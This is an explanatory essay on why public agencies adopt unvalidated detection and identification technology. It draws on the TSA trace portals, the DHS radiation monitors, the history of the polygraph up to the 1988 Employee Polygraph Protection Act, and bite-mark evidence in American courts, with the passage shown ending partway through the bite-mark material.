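# Why public agencies adopt unvalidated technology, and what slows them

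## What it means to validate a technology, and who can stop its adoption

Public agencies such as police forces, courts, border services and benefit offices use technology to detect things, identify people and decide cases. They often adopt a method before anyone independent of its makers has shown that it works where they will use it. An early example is the polygraph, or lie detector, which American police took up in the 1920s. Later examples include matching bite marks to a suspect's teeth, locating gunfire with networks of microphones, facial recognition, and software that decides who owes the state money. The newest are AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human approval of each step. In each case, the questions are why the agency did not wait for that evidence and who could have made it wait.

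The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handled two purchases of detection equipment in the 2000s in opposite ways. In January 2006 its Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, began installing explosives trace portals, booths that blow air over a passenger and analyse the particles that come loose. Tests of earlier models in 2004 and 2005 had suggested that the machines were unreliable in airports, and the models TSA installed had never been tried at a working checkpoint. According to *Aviation Security* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, TSA officials knew of the earlier results and said they went ahead to respond quickly to the threat of suicide bombers. The machines broke down often and cost more to maintain than TSA had expected, and the programme was halted in June 2006. Blogger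 Paul (2009), who wrote under that name on TSA's blog, put the total spending at about $29.6 million. TSA had bought 207 portals and had 94 in airports at the peak (GAO counted 101).

The other purchase was radiation monitors for trucks and cargo containers. The monitors already at the border could detect radiation but could not identify its source, so harmless loads of granite or kitty litter set them off. DHS planned to spend $2 billion to $3 billion on replacements that would do both. Congress, worried about cost and performance, barred full-scale purchase until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified a "significant increase in operational effectiveness". DHS turned that phrase into measurable criteria. One required the new monitors to send at least 80% fewer harmless trucks for a second inspection than the old ones.

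Customs and Border Protection, whose officers would have to use the monitors, then tried them at land crossings in Detroit and Laredo and at the seaports of Long Beach and New York. In early 2009 the new monitors sent more trucks for second inspection than the old ones, and the agency stopped the trial after about two weeks. Engineers raised the software's alarm thresholds, and that summer the reduction in second inspections reached about 70%, still short of the target. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2013) also reports that some units would not switch on or run long enough to finish a day of testing. DHS cancelled the programme in October 2011.

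Testing first was expensive. Government Executive's *Homeland Security cancels troubled radiation detector effort* (2011) put the spending at roughly $230 million over five years, nearly eight times what TSA lost on its portals. But the trials kept DHS from making a purchase ten times as large as that $230 million. TSA had no such protection when it put its portals in airports.

### How often an alarm is right

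Validating a method means testing it independently, in conditions like those of real use, to show how often it is right and wrong. A single accuracy figure is not enough, because a method can either miss a real case or flag something it should not have, which is called a false positive. The truck full of granite was a false positive. Raising an alarm threshold, as the engineers did with the radiation monitors, generally reduces false positives but causes the method to miss more real cases.

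An officer looking at an alarm wants to know something else again, namely how likely this alarm is to be correct. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are correct. It depends on the method and also on the base rate, the share of cases in which the thing looked for is really present:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

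Sensitivity is the share of real cases a method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags.

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are smugglers, with a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time for smugglers and honest travellers alike. It flags 90 of the 100 smugglers. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 honest travellers, which is 990 people. Of the 1,080 people flagged, 90 are smugglers, so the positive predictive value is about 8%, and eleven alarms in twelve are wrong. If half the people screened were smugglers, the same test would be right in 90% of its alarms. A supplier can therefore quote "90% accurate" truthfully in both settings. (A device that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate in the first one.)

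A second test helps only if its errors are different from the first test's. If the agency put the 1,080 through another 90% test with unrelated errors, 81 smugglers and 99 honest travellers would remain, and the positive predictive value would rise to 45%. At the border, a second monitor of the same type adds very little because it will react to granite again. The useful check comes afterwards, when an officer brings a handheld detector that can identify the source.

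### Three questions that agencies merge

Validating a method involves three questions. The first is whether it measures what it claims to measure, which a laboratory or controlled trial can test. The second is whether it works in the field, with ordinary staff, bad weather and worn parts. That requires a trial on site, and the result can go out of date. GAO has reported that in 2015 and 2016 DHS tested a sample of explosives and liquid scanners already in airports, and some no longer met the detection requirements they had once passed. The third question is whether using the method improves the outcome the agency wants, which good results on the first two do not establish.

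Licence plate readers are cameras with software that checks passing cars against lists of wanted plates. They do read plates, and in a 2012 survey, 68% of agencies said the readers had helped them recover more stolen vehicles. Yet a randomised experiment in Mesa, Arizona, found no relationship between the number of plates scanned and the rate of vehicle theft, and a George Mason University study of readers in high-crime spots found no appreciable effect on theft either. *Research on the Impact of Technology on Policing Strategy in the 21st Century* (Strom, 2016) reviews all three. The results are compatible, since police can recover more cars while thieves steal just as many, and which result matters depends on why the force bought the cameras.

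Matthew Barter and Ian Adams make the same point about newer products in *Technology, Trust, and Taxpayer Dollars* (Police Chief Magazine, April 2026). They write that gunshot detection may speed up notification and evidence recovery but is unlikely by itself to cut gun homicides by much. In one large evaluation, AI tools for writing police reports did not make the writing faster.

### Why agencies buy before they know

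Operational pressure is any demand on an agency to act now. The TSA portals came out of a crisis. A mandate can also create pressure, as in 2017, when Canada's telecommunications regulator required emergency services to adopt a new generation of 911 technology. Staff shortages and budget cuts make anything that promises to save hours attractive, whether or not it does. Funding restricted to one purpose can add to the pressure. According to Strom, 11% of US state police and highway patrols had in-car cameras before the Justice Department began paying them to install the cameras in 2000, and nearly three-quarters had them by 2004.

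The largest study of how American police choose technology is Strom's, which the research institute RTI International and the Police Executive Research Forum carried out for the National Institute of Justice. They surveyed more than 1,200 state and local agencies, analysed 749 replies and visited 22 agencies. Nearly all the agencies (96%) used at least one of 18 core technologies, but nationally the researchers found little connection between what an agency bought and the kind of policing it said it practised. *Harmonizing Police Technology Acquisitions with Policing Strategy* (Haskins and Chapman, 2018) describes the purchases as often ad hoc, driven by executives' decisions, perceived needs, community demands and available funding. The connection between purchases and policing style was stronger in agencies with 250 or more officers, but these make up only 4% of the total. Some 70% of agencies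 have fewer than 25 officers, which seems too few to run a controlled trial.

Hill (2024), in *The Acquisition and Implementation of Risk Technologies by Canadian Police Services*, examines the decision more closely but on a much smaller sample, using 27 survey replies, interviews with 11 police staff and 71 strategic plans. Most forces had a formal procedure, with written requirements, competing bids and a trial on site, but most also bypassed it. Of the 15 that explained their latest purchase, seven had informally polled other forces, five had bought what a grant or other outside funder specified, and only two said a supplier had approached them. Yet every interviewee named trade shows as a strong influence. One described chiefs seeing a "really shiny thing" and wanting it before anyone had identified the problem. Perhaps the survey replies described the last step of a purchase and the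 interviews the first, when somebody comes back from a conference with an idea.

A purchase that begins with a supplier's offer, rather than a need the agency has defined, is a vendor-driven acquisition. Hill and O'Connor (2024), in *Towards a Macro-Level Theoretical Understanding of Police Services' Acquisition of Risk Technologies*, list techniques that vendors use: discounts for forces that agree to give testimonials and host visitors, contracts without competing bids, and free trials that individual officers may accept without their chiefs' knowledge. Testimonials are the most misleading of these for anyone looking for evidence, because the next buyer may mistake them for independent opinions.

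### Why agencies copy one another

The standard explanation of this copying comes from a 1983 paper by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, since reprinted as *The iron cage revisited* (2000), on why organisations in the same field grow alike even as each tries to improve itself. They described three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from whoever controls an organisation's money or legal standing. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who cannot tell what works copy others who seem to know. Normative pressure comes from the professions, as people with the same training carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

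Harrison's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (2024) retells one of DiMaggio and Powell's examples, the New York public television station WNET. When the Reagan administration cut its funding, the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington, and consultants advised it to replace its many small independent departments with a top-down structure much like any other broadcaster's. Police purchasing fits DiMaggio and Powell's account well. A grant that names a product is a coercive pressure, an informal poll of other forces is mimetic, and a chiefs' conference is at least partly normative.

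A small force with no research staff can reasonably wait for a large one to go first and learn something from it with little effort, as several of Hill's interviewees described doing. But if the first force never measured the technology's effects, ten forces that copy it have no more evidence than it had, even though the supplier can now truthfully list eleven customers. Barter and Adams add that even a sound result in one place may not hold in another, where staffing, policies and crime differ.

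### Who can say no

A check is any person, body or rule that can stop, delay or limit an adoption. Legislatures have the most direct power, since they can ban a technology or attach conditions to its funding, as Congress did with the radiation monitors. Courts can refuse to admit a method's results as evidence, but only in cases that reach them and only if a lawyer objects. People harmed by a system can sue for damages or an order to stop its use, and may force the agency to hand over records it would never have published.

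Auditors, scientific panels and the press cannot forbid a technology, so their effect depends on who acts on their findings. GAO says its criticism of early tests of the radiation monitors was part of the reason Congress added the certification condition. The National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, separately reported that the 2008 tests were too weak to support conclusions about how the monitors would perform. Auditors can also start work without a scandal. The Toronto Auditor General's *Audit of the Toronto Police Service's Information Technology Governance* (2026), for example, came from the office's regular work plan.

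Whether testing rules work depends on how they are worded and who enforces them. TSA's guidance was to test equipment in working conditions before deploying it, but managers were free to ignore the guidance and did. In January 2012, GAO reported that even after the portals failed, DHS had approved full-body scanners for nationwide use without full knowledge of TSA's revised specifications. US federal rules on testing AI face the same difficulty with wording and enforcement.

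Suppliers can also act as a check by refusing to sell or by limiting use in the contract, but more often their contracts weaken the other checks. Hill and O'Connor describe non-disclosure agreements that keep a purchase hidden from the public and out of a judge's reach. Courts, legislatures and newspapers that don't know about a system cannot question it.

### What the known cases cannot show

Histories of this subject are seriously skewed toward failures, because when an agency bought an untested system that worked, auditors, judges and reporters had little reason to write about it. These failures can show how pressure overcame caution and which check eventually acted, but not how often early adoption turns out well, as it did with DNA typing in the courts.

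The surveys of buyers are more favorable, but they do not fill the gap. Strom's team concluded that technology was generally making American police more efficient and better informed, and none of the 18 Canadian forces that rated their latest purchase for Hill said it had fallen short of expectations. These buyers were rating their own purchases, mostly without a comparison group. The purchases surely include some successes that drew little attention, and probably some failures that nobody measured.

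Agencies do not always document what went wrong, even when a programme fails. The office behind the cancelled radiation monitors did not plan to review the failure until DHS management ordered it to, nine months after the cancellation. The review produced 32 lessons. When GAO asked DHS for similar earlier reports on other cancelled programmes, officials could not provide one.

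## The polygraph from 1921 to the 1988 limits on private employers

In the ten years to 1962, agencies in the US Defense Department gave about 200,000 polygraph tests but never collected data on how often they were right. *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964), a review written for the department, found that nearly every examiner believed in the method but nobody could produce acceptable data to support it. The department kept the review secret until 1964, by which time American police had used the polygraph for more than forty years.

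### Marston, Larson and Keeler

In 1895 the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso claimed that he could tell guilty suspects from innocent ones by watching their pulse and blood pressure under questioning. William Moulton Marston began experiments on blood pressure and lying at Harvard in 1915. During the First World War he headed a committee of psychologists that studied deception tests for use against spies. The committee rated Marston's own test 97% reliable and recommended that the War Department appoint him to use it. The Secretary of War, Newton Baker, took no action. This history comes from a 1976 report by the House Committee on Government Operations. The American Polygraph Association (1976), the examiners' professional body, reprinted the report in its journal with a note of strong disagreement.

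Marston took blood-pressure readings at intervals. In 1921 John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, with a doctorate in physiology, built a machine that recorded blood pressure, pulse and breathing together, and he later used it on hundreds of suspects. This was the polygraph's first official use. His chief, August Vollmer, was a leading police reformer who opposed the "third degree", the beatings, threats and sleep deprivation that American detectives often used to extract confessions. The machine offered a way to get confessions without these methods. For that purpose it only had to convince suspects that lying was pointless, so the police had little reason to find out how often it was right.

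Leonarde Keeler, who had worked for Vollmer as a high-school student, added a sensor for the skin's electrical resistance and called the device the Keeler polygraph. He developed interrogation methods at Northwestern University's crime laboratory from 1930 to 1938, then went into business for himself. In 1944 the *Saturday Evening Post* ran a series about him called "The Magic Lie Detector". Marston became a popular writer and created Wonder Woman, whose lasso compels people to tell the truth. Larson turned against the machine and spent much of his later life objecting to how others used it.

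### What the machine records

A polygraph records breathing through rubber tubes around the chest and abdomen, pulse and blood pressure through a cuff on the upper arm, and sweating through electrodes on the fingertips. All of these change with arousal. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a review by psychologists for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported no known bodily response that occurs only in deception. Anger, embarrassment or surprise can also speed up the heart, and an innocent man has good reason to react when the police ask about his wife's murder. As Orlansky wrote, the problem is to determine why a person is responding emotionally.

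An examiner therefore has to compare one reaction with another. In criminal cases, most examiners use the control-question test. Suppose $750 has gone missing from an office and the police suspect a clerk.

1. The examiner interviews the clerk for 20 to 90 minutes, explains the machine and stresses that it will make any lie obvious.
2. In the same interview he prepares control questions, which concern past misdeeds of the same general kind. He might ask whether the clerk ever stole anything from a workplace before the age of 25. If the clerk admits to taking pencils, the examiner adds "other than what we have discussed" and carries on until the clerk says no. He wants the clerk to feel unsure of that answer, or even to be lying.
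3. He attaches the sensors and may do a card trick. The clerk picks a numbered card and denies each number in turn, and the examiner names the card from the chart. Some examiners have marked the cards to be certain of getting it right, though federal agencies do not.
4. He asks about ten yes-or-no questions, 15 to 20 seconds apart. Some concern the missing $750, some are control questions and some are neutral, such as whether today is Tuesday. He usually runs the list at least three times.
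5. He compares the reactions. A stronger reaction to the $750 questions counts towards deception, and a stronger reaction to the control questions counts towards truthfulness. Scores in between are inconclusive.
6. If the clerk fails, the examiner invites him to explain his reactions and tries to draw out a confession.

The test assumes that an innocent clerk will worry more about a vague question on his past than about one on the theft that could get him fired. The psychologist David Lykken doubted this and estimated in 1981 that the test wrongly failed about half of innocent people.

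The concealed-information test avoids that assumption because the examiner looks for knowledge of the crime instead of lies. He picks details that only the thief and the police would know, such as where the thief hid the money, and lists each one with plausible alternatives: the men's room, the coat rack, the windowsill, a locker, the office. A guilty person should react most strongly to the true detail, while an innocent person should react to all five about equally. An innocent person would react most to the right answer by chance one time in five, and would do so on five such questions in a row only once in 3,125 times.

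That calculation holds only if an innocent person would find the true answer no more likely than the others. It fails if a newspaper or detective has revealed the details, or if the suspect witnessed the theft but did not commit it. A guilty person who never noticed the coat rack will pass. The test also requires a known crime, so employers can't use it to find out whether a job applicant has ever stolen anything.

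Examiners mostly tested job applicants with an older format, in which they compared reactions to relevant questions with reactions to neutral ones. Anybody can tell which questions are relevant, so truthful people may react to them too. Researchers had studied this format less than any other.

### *Frye v. United States*

Courts were the first to object. Before James Frye, a 19-year-old in Washington, DC, was tried for murder, Marston measured his blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth when he denied the killing. The judge would not let Marston testify about the result or repeat the test in court, and the jury convicted Frye. He appealed, and in 1923 the appeals court upheld the judge's decision. It ruled that expert testimony must rest on a principle that has "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that Marston's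 test had not reached that point among physiologists and psychologists.

Most American courts adopted this "general acceptance" test for new scientific evidence, and it governed the federal courts until the Supreme Court replaced it in 1993. A judge applying it has to find out what the experts think, which is easier than finding out how often a method is wrong. The test also doesn't specify which experts count, and if polygraph examiners are the relevant field, the polygraph gained general acceptance long ago.

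The ruling was the first binding restriction on the technology, but it applied only to evidence at trial. Orlansky explains that a court would not admit the charts, but the examiner could testify to a confession the suspect made during the test. The ruling therefore did little to hinder detectives who wanted confessions. The two sides could also agree in advance to admit a result, and prosecutors sometimes dropped charges informally when a suspect passed. Employers and security agencies could still use the test to reject job applicants, since they did not need a court's permission.

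### The Cold War and private hiring

Detectives use the polygraph to question suspects about a crime that has already happened, but during the Cold War security agencies used it to screen job applicants for Communist membership, contact with foreign agents and anything that might expose them to blackmail, which at the time included homosexuality. In 1952 Senator Wayne Morse complained that some of the Defense Department's questions to applicants were salacious. Agencies also tested refugees and foreign agents whose backgrounds they could not check. In one year the Army tested 3,494 Cubans who wanted to enlist.

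Congress learned the scale of federal polygraph use only after 1963, when the executive branch proposed using lie detectors to find the source of a leak. The Library of Congress told a House subcommittee that nobody had studied federal use, so the subcommittee sent questionnaires to 58 agencies. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Use of Polygraphs by the Federal Government* (1964), 19 agencies allowed the device. Together they reported 19,122 tests in fiscal 1963, 512 machines and 639 authorised operators. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, both routinely tested job applicants and would not say how many.

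Private examiners sold tests to banks, supermarkets and department stores. One estimate put employers' losses from staff theft at up to $10 billion a year, and a polygraph test was quicker than a background check. In a survey of 143 firms, a fifth used the polygraph. Those firms ranked efficiency first among their reasons and moral considerations last, while firms that did not use it ranked validity and reliability second.

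By 1983, 18 states and the District of Columbia limited testing by employers, but firms found ways around the laws. An employer could tell a worker that he was suspected of theft and would keep his job if he found some way to show his innocence.

### The House committee's 1965 report

In March 1965 the House committee became the first official body to issue an adverse finding on the method itself. "There is no 'lie detector,' neither machine nor human," it wrote. It urged the government to study the polygraph's accuracy, limit its use to the most serious national security and criminal cases, and make tests truly voluntary.

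The committee could only recommend, but the executive branch acted on part of its advice. In July the Defense Department issued rules on how to conduct tests and train examiners. Later regulations barred most agencies from screening applicants for ordinary civil service posts. By 1973 federal agencies other than the CIA and NSA gave about 3,900 tests a year, a fall of four-fifths in ten years. (Some of that fall was the end of the Cuban enlistments.)

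The Defense Department planned six studies of the polygraph, and the Air Force provided $200,000 in 1966. The programme spent a little over half of the money and received nothing for fiscal 1968. One result was a 1969 study by the psychologist Philip Bersh, which compared examiners' verdicts in military criminal cases with those of four military lawyers who read the files without the polygraph results. It appeared 48 years after Larson's first machine and is the earliest field study that the Office of Technology Assessment later accepted as sound enough to count. The study was not fully independent, because the Defense Department paid for it and was the largest federal user of the test.

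In 1976 the House committee went further and recommended that the government stop using polygraphs altogether. Thirteen members dissented, pointing out that no witness at the hearings had asked for a complete ban. Congress did not act on the recommendation, and by 1982 federal testing was back up to 22,597 examinations. The NSA, which by then disclosed its numbers, accounted for 9,672 of them.

### What the 1983 review found

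In March 1983 President Reagan authorised agencies to require polygraph tests when investigating leaks of classified information. The Defense Department also drafted plans to screen staff with access to the most sensitive material. Congress put the department's plans on hold until April 1984. Jack Brooks, who chaired the House committee, asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the science supported the plans.

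Earlier reviewers had put the polygraph's average accuracy anywhere from 64% to 98%. The office's staff set minimum standards and found 24 studies of the control-question test that met them. Ten used real criminal cases and 14 used staged crimes, mostly with students. The results appear in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the review:

| Result | Real cases: range (average) | Staged crimes: range (average) |
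|---|---|---|
| Guilty people correctly failed | 70.6–98.6% (86.3%) | 35.4–100% (63.7%) |
| Innocent people correctly passed | 12.5–94.1% (76%) | 32–91% (57.9%) |
| Innocent people wrongly failed (false positives) | 0–75% (19.1%) | 2–50.7% (14.1%) |
| Guilty people wrongly passed | 0–29.4% (10.2%) | 0–28.7% (10.4%) |

The remaining tests were inconclusive, which the office counted as a failure to identify the person correctly.

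Some of the spread comes from the difficulty of knowing who was guilty. The 12.5% figure comes from one examiner, who passed one of eight suspects whose cases had ended in their favour in court, but courts also release guilty people for lack of proof. Of the 17 suspects in his cases whom a panel of lawyers and a judge considered innocent, he had passed five, which is still poor.

Most of the other field studies relied on confessions to establish guilt, which probably makes the test look more accurate than it is. Examiners press the people who fail for a confession. A guilty person who passes usually goes home without confessing, and an innocent person who fails usually has nothing to confess, so both kinds of error tend to drop out of the sample. The studies that used staged crimes avoid this problem, but a student in a laboratory has far less to fear than a murder suspect.

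The office concluded that in criminal investigations the control-question test detects deception better than chance, with error rates that could be significant. It found almost no research on using the test for screening, and no scientific basis for doing so. Screening also flags mostly innocent people, because few of those tested are guilty. If one of 1,000 employees is leaking secrets and the test is 95% accurate, it will flag the leaker and about 50 innocent colleagues, so only about 2% of those flagged will be guilty. At the average error rates from real criminal cases, it would flag about 190 innocent people, though nobody had shown that those rates apply to screening.

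In one study, ten polygraph examiners at a government agency agreed 96% of the time on whether a job applicant had reacted to a question, but examiners can agree on a reaction and still be wrong about its cause.

### The defence that people confess

Users defended the polygraph on grounds other than accuracy. People confess during polygraph tests, sometimes before the examiner has switched the machine on, and a confession is useful whatever the chart shows. NSA told the office that it did not use the idea of truth versus deception, and that the information people gave before and after the questions mattered most. Garwood (1985), who directed NSA's polygraph research laboratory, told fellow examiners that hiring generally depends on a system of decisions, not one test.

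A 1980 survey for the Director of Central Intelligence covered 507 background investigations that the CIA had carried out over four months, and scored each technique by how much adverse information it produced. The polygraph scored 6.59 for admissions, compared with 1.08 for investigative interviews and 0.28 for paper checks alone. But the CIA used the polygraph last, after a full investigation, so the earlier work may have contributed to its score. More than half of the problems that came out concerned drink and drugs, about a quarter concerned sexual or other "immoral" conduct, and none concerned loyalty.

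Testing this claim about outcomes requires having the same examiners question similar people with and without a machine. Orlansky had noted in 1962 that nobody knew how much the polygraph added to an ordinary interrogation. It may well add something, because a suspect who believes in the machine has a reason to confess, and police can verify a confession that leads them to the stolen money. That might be enough for Vollmer's purpose, which was to get detectives to stop hitting people.

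Still, the argument justifies much less than agencies did with the test. It gives no reason to trust a person who passes, yet a trained spy is the person most likely to pass, and the agency may then stop looking. If the test is useful only for drawing confessions, a failed test should not count against someone who admits nothing, but NSA described the result as one factor among several in its decisions. Some people also confess to things they have not done. The technique depends on people believing in the machine, which gives its users a reason not to publicise its error rates.

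### Shultz and the federal government

The Pentagon got some of what it wanted. A House bill to limit federal polygraph testing went to the Armed Services Committee in September 1984 (American Polygraph Association, 1984) and never became law. The following year, according to Time's *To Catch a Mole*, Congress gave the Defense Department special authority to test about 3,500 officials with access to highly secret information, beyond its routine testing.

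The most effective resistance came from Secretary of State George Shultz, who learned in December 1985 of a White House plan to give polygraph tests to people who held classified information. He told reporters that the day the government told him it did not trust him would be "the day that I leave". The Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Says He’ll Resign If He Has to Take Lie Test* reports that he also objected that the tests could implicate innocent people and that spies could probably train themselves to beat them. Both points were in the 1983 review.

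Reagan soon announced that neither he nor Shultz would have to take a polygraph test, as the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Exempts Himself and Shultz From Lie Test* reported. In his diary, Reagan (1985) called the press accounts of compulsory tests for 100,000 employees a distortion and described Shultz as "a non-believer in lie detector tests". The White House also cut the testing plan back sharply.

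Shultz later told Congress that his department would use voluntary tests in three narrow circumstances, according to *Shultz Speaks Out Against Lie Detector Tests for Employees*. His successors kept to his position for the next 20 years, though The Foreign Service Journal (2005) notes that a later secretary could drop it because it was only internal policy. An NSA clerk with the same doubts could not have changed anything by threatening to resign.

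### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988

Private employees did better through legislation. The House Committee on Education and Labor (1987) held hearings in March and April 1987 on lie detectors at work. The House passed a bill that November by 254 to 158, the Senate passed its version by 69 to 27, and Reagan signed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act on 27 June 1988. The act bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test to screen applicants or check on staff.

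The Act still lets security firms and drug companies test some applicants. It also lets any private employer ask a worker to take a test while investigating a specific theft or similar loss, if the worker had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect them. This second exception follows the evidence fairly closely, since the polygraph had done best when there was a known crime and a few suspects.

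The largest exception is for federal, state and local agencies, which may still test their own staff and applicants. Federal security agencies may also test certain contractors. The evidence did not justify this exception, because the 1983 review had found no more support for screening intelligence staff than for screening private employees.

Politics better explains why the 1988 limits covered private employers but not federal agencies. Private testing was widespread, and the people it harmed were ordinary voters. Senators heard that 400,000 workers a year suffered after wrongly failing a test. An earlier estimate put the total number of employment tests at only 300,000 a year, so either testing had grown very fast or at least one figure was a guess. The 1988 bill also came from the committee that handles labour law, whereas the 1984 bill on federal testing had needed the approval of the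 committee that oversees the military. Including the CIA and the Pentagon would probably have defeated the 1988 bill.

National security cannot fully explain the exemption for public employers, which also covers a town police department hiring a patrol officer. Both the Act and the exemption were still in force in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007) describes a 2002 finding by the National Academy of Sciences that again questioned polygraph screening. Congress had exempted the agencies concerned from the Act.

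## Bite-mark evidence and DNA typing in the courts, 1975 to 2008

The *Frye* rule kept polygraph charts, but not bite-mark evidence, out of most American trials. From 1975 on, judges let dentists testify that a defendant's teeth had made a wound, although hardly anyone had tested whether dentists could tell. DNA typing reached the courts almost as quickly in the late 1980s, and it also had serious faults. Outside scientists exposed those faults within two years, and laboratories fixed most of them within ten. DNA results then began to show that bite-mark testimony had put innocent people in prison.

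### How a dentist compares a bite with a suspect's teeth

Forensic dentists are good at identifying the dead from dental records. After an air crash they have a passenger list, often a complete set of teeth, and X-rays that show each passenger's fillings. A bite mark, by contrast, shows a few front teeth in flesh that stretches and swells, and almost anybody might have made it. *Identification from Bitemarks* (2014), a chapter in a legal treatise whose scientific half is by the dentist and lawyer C. Michael Bowers, describes the comparison. It goes roughly like this:

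1. The dentist decides whether the injury is a bite at all, and calls it definite, probable or possible.
2. He photographs and measures the mark, swabs it for saliva and sometimes takes a mould of it.
3. He makes plaster casts of the suspect's teeth, usually under a court order.
4. From the casts he prepares an overlay, an outline of the biting edges on clear film. Dentists have made overlays by hand tracing, photocopying, X-ray and computer, and the results differ.
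5. He lays the outline over a photograph of the wound and looks for features that agree, such as a gap or a twisted tooth.
6. He states a conclusion. The strongest on the scale is "reasonable medical certainty", meaning no practical possibility that someone else was the biter.

Nobody has established how many features must agree before a dentist can declare a match. In the 1980s the examiners' professional board published a scoring sheet that gave points for teeth of the same number, size and position (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The board soon dropped the point values as unreliable.

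Bite-mark comparison rests on three premises. The first is that each person's front teeth are unique. Raymond Rawson and a colleague argued this in 1984 from measurements of how much teeth vary, but they did not show that the features vary independently. In a crowded jaw, one twisted tooth may well make another more likely. Even if every full set of teeth is unique, the few teeth that leave a mark may not be.

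The second premise is that skin records the teeth accurately. David Whittaker ran what seems to be the first independent test in 1975, when he had two forensic dentists match bites to models of teeth. They were right 98.8% of the time with bites in wax, about 64% with bites in pigskin, and 16% with photographs of the pigskin taken a day after the bite. In a murder case, a dentist often has only photographs of a wound at least a day old.

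The third premise is that examiners read the record reliably. They usually compare the wound with one person's teeth and know that the police suspect that person. In a case published in 1990, two forensic dentists said that an injury was definitely a human bite and matched a suspect's teeth exactly. Further tests showed that it was not a bite.

### *People v. Marx*

In February 1974 someone strangled Lovey Benovsky, a California woman of about 75, and left an oval wound on her nose. Police suspected her weekend lodger, Walter Marx, who spent five weeks in jail before he let a dentist take casts of his teeth. Investigators then exhumed her body in Texas, seven weeks after the killing, to make a mould of the wound.

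Three dentists testified that Marx's teeth had made the bite mark. One of them, Gerald Vale of the Los Angeles coroner's office, had refused to give a firm opinion on any earlier bite mark. He called this one the clearest he had ever seen, in person or in print. During the experiments, an investigating officer let Vale press casts of Marx's teeth into his arm and nose.

Marx appealed, arguing that the bite-mark evidence should not have been admitted. Kaus (1975), in *People v. Marx*, wrote for the appeals court that there was "no established science of identifying persons from bite marks" and no evidence of orderly experiments, but the court upheld the conviction. He reasoned that the *Frye* rule protects courts from having to take an expert on faith, as they must with a polygraph chart. Here the trial judge could compare the casts and photographs himself. The dentists had also applied established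 tools, such as X-rays, moulds and microscopes, to a new problem.

The main difficulty, which is missing from both arguments, is that a judge can see that a set of teeth fits a wound but not how many other people's teeth would fit it as well. Nobody had counted how many would, and good moulds don't show it.

The evidence in this case was unusually strong for a bite mark. Vale, Sognnaes and colleagues (1976), in *Unusual Three-Dimensional Bite Mark Evidence in a Homicide Case*, stressed the depth of the bite and how distinctive Marx's teeth were. The trial judge, who sat without a jury, still said he might have had a reasonable doubt on the bite mark alone. He convicted Marx of manslaughter on the evidence as a whole.

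### Precedent in place of testing

Bite-mark comparison first reached an American appeals court in 1954, before *Marx*, in the Texas case *Doyle v. State*. A burglar had left a half-eaten piece of cheese, and the sheriff asked the suspect to bite another. A firearms examiner and a dentist said the same teeth had bitten both. Doyle's lawyer argued only that the bite amounted to a confession taken without a warning, so the judges never considered whether the comparison worked. Twenty years later, another Texas court cited *Doyle* in rejecting a complaint that nobody had proved the method reliable.

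Illinois followed in 1976 with *People v. Milone*, a murder case in which three dentists testified for the prosecution and four for the defence. The defence dentists showed that their profession was divided over whether a bite in flesh could identify anyone. The appeals judges called the technique a "logical extension" of identifying accident victims and cited the two Texas cases and *Marx*. None of those cases had produced any data, and Milone's teeth were apparently more ordinary than Marx's. Milone served nearly twenty years. Lowell Levine, one of his defence experts, later found the bite indistinguishable from one on another victim. Investigators had linked that second bite to a different man, who had confessed to the murder Milone was imprisoned for, then recanted.

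In 1978 a California court ruled, based on the testimony of three forensic dentists, that bite-mark identification now had general acceptance. Ted Bundy's 1979 trial in Miami, which was televised nationally, made the technique famous. Bundy had killed two students in a Florida sorority house. Levine, this time for the prosecution, and Richard Souviron, a Miami dentist, matched Bundy's uneven teeth to a bite on one of the victims. Bundy was surely guilty, but one correct match is very little evidence of how often such matches are wrong, especially when there is other evidence against the defendant.

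In 1976 the dentists founded the American Board of Forensic Odontology to certify examiners. It certified thirteen of them without the casework, training and examination it requires of other candidates. The board's guidelines made the terminology more uniform but did not address how reliable the comparisons were. A board certificate was still useful in court, because judges applying *Frye* mostly treated the people the board certified as the relevant field.

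*Identification from Bitemarks* claims that the courts persuaded forensic dentists that they could identify biters. Before *Marx*, many of these dentists, perhaps most, doubted that they could do so in more than a rare case. Fewer doubted it once judges had admitted the evidence. The great majority of the American rulings on bite marks came after 1980.

### *Daubert* and the error rate

The 1993 Supreme Court ruling that replaced *Frye* in the federal courts, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, came from a civil suit over whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects. The justices used it to tell judges that they must check for themselves whether scientific evidence is valid. Thompson (1993), in *Evaluating the Admissibility of New Genetic Identification Tests*, lists the factors they named:

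- whether anyone can test the method, and has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards control how people carry it out;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

Under the Supreme Court's 1993 Daubert ruling, no single factor decides whether scientific testimony is reliable enough to admit. The ruling bound only federal judges, but many states adopted its standard. In 1999 the Court extended the standard to all expert testimony, including testimony based on experience.

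That same year the dentists' board gave its members a test. Sixty asked for the materials and 26 returned answers. Each had six months to compare four bite marks, three in skin and one in cheese, with seven sets of teeth. Bowers and another dentist analysed the raw data and found that, per case, a median of 63.5% of the examiners had linked the mark to an innocent person's teeth and a median of 22% had missed the real biter.

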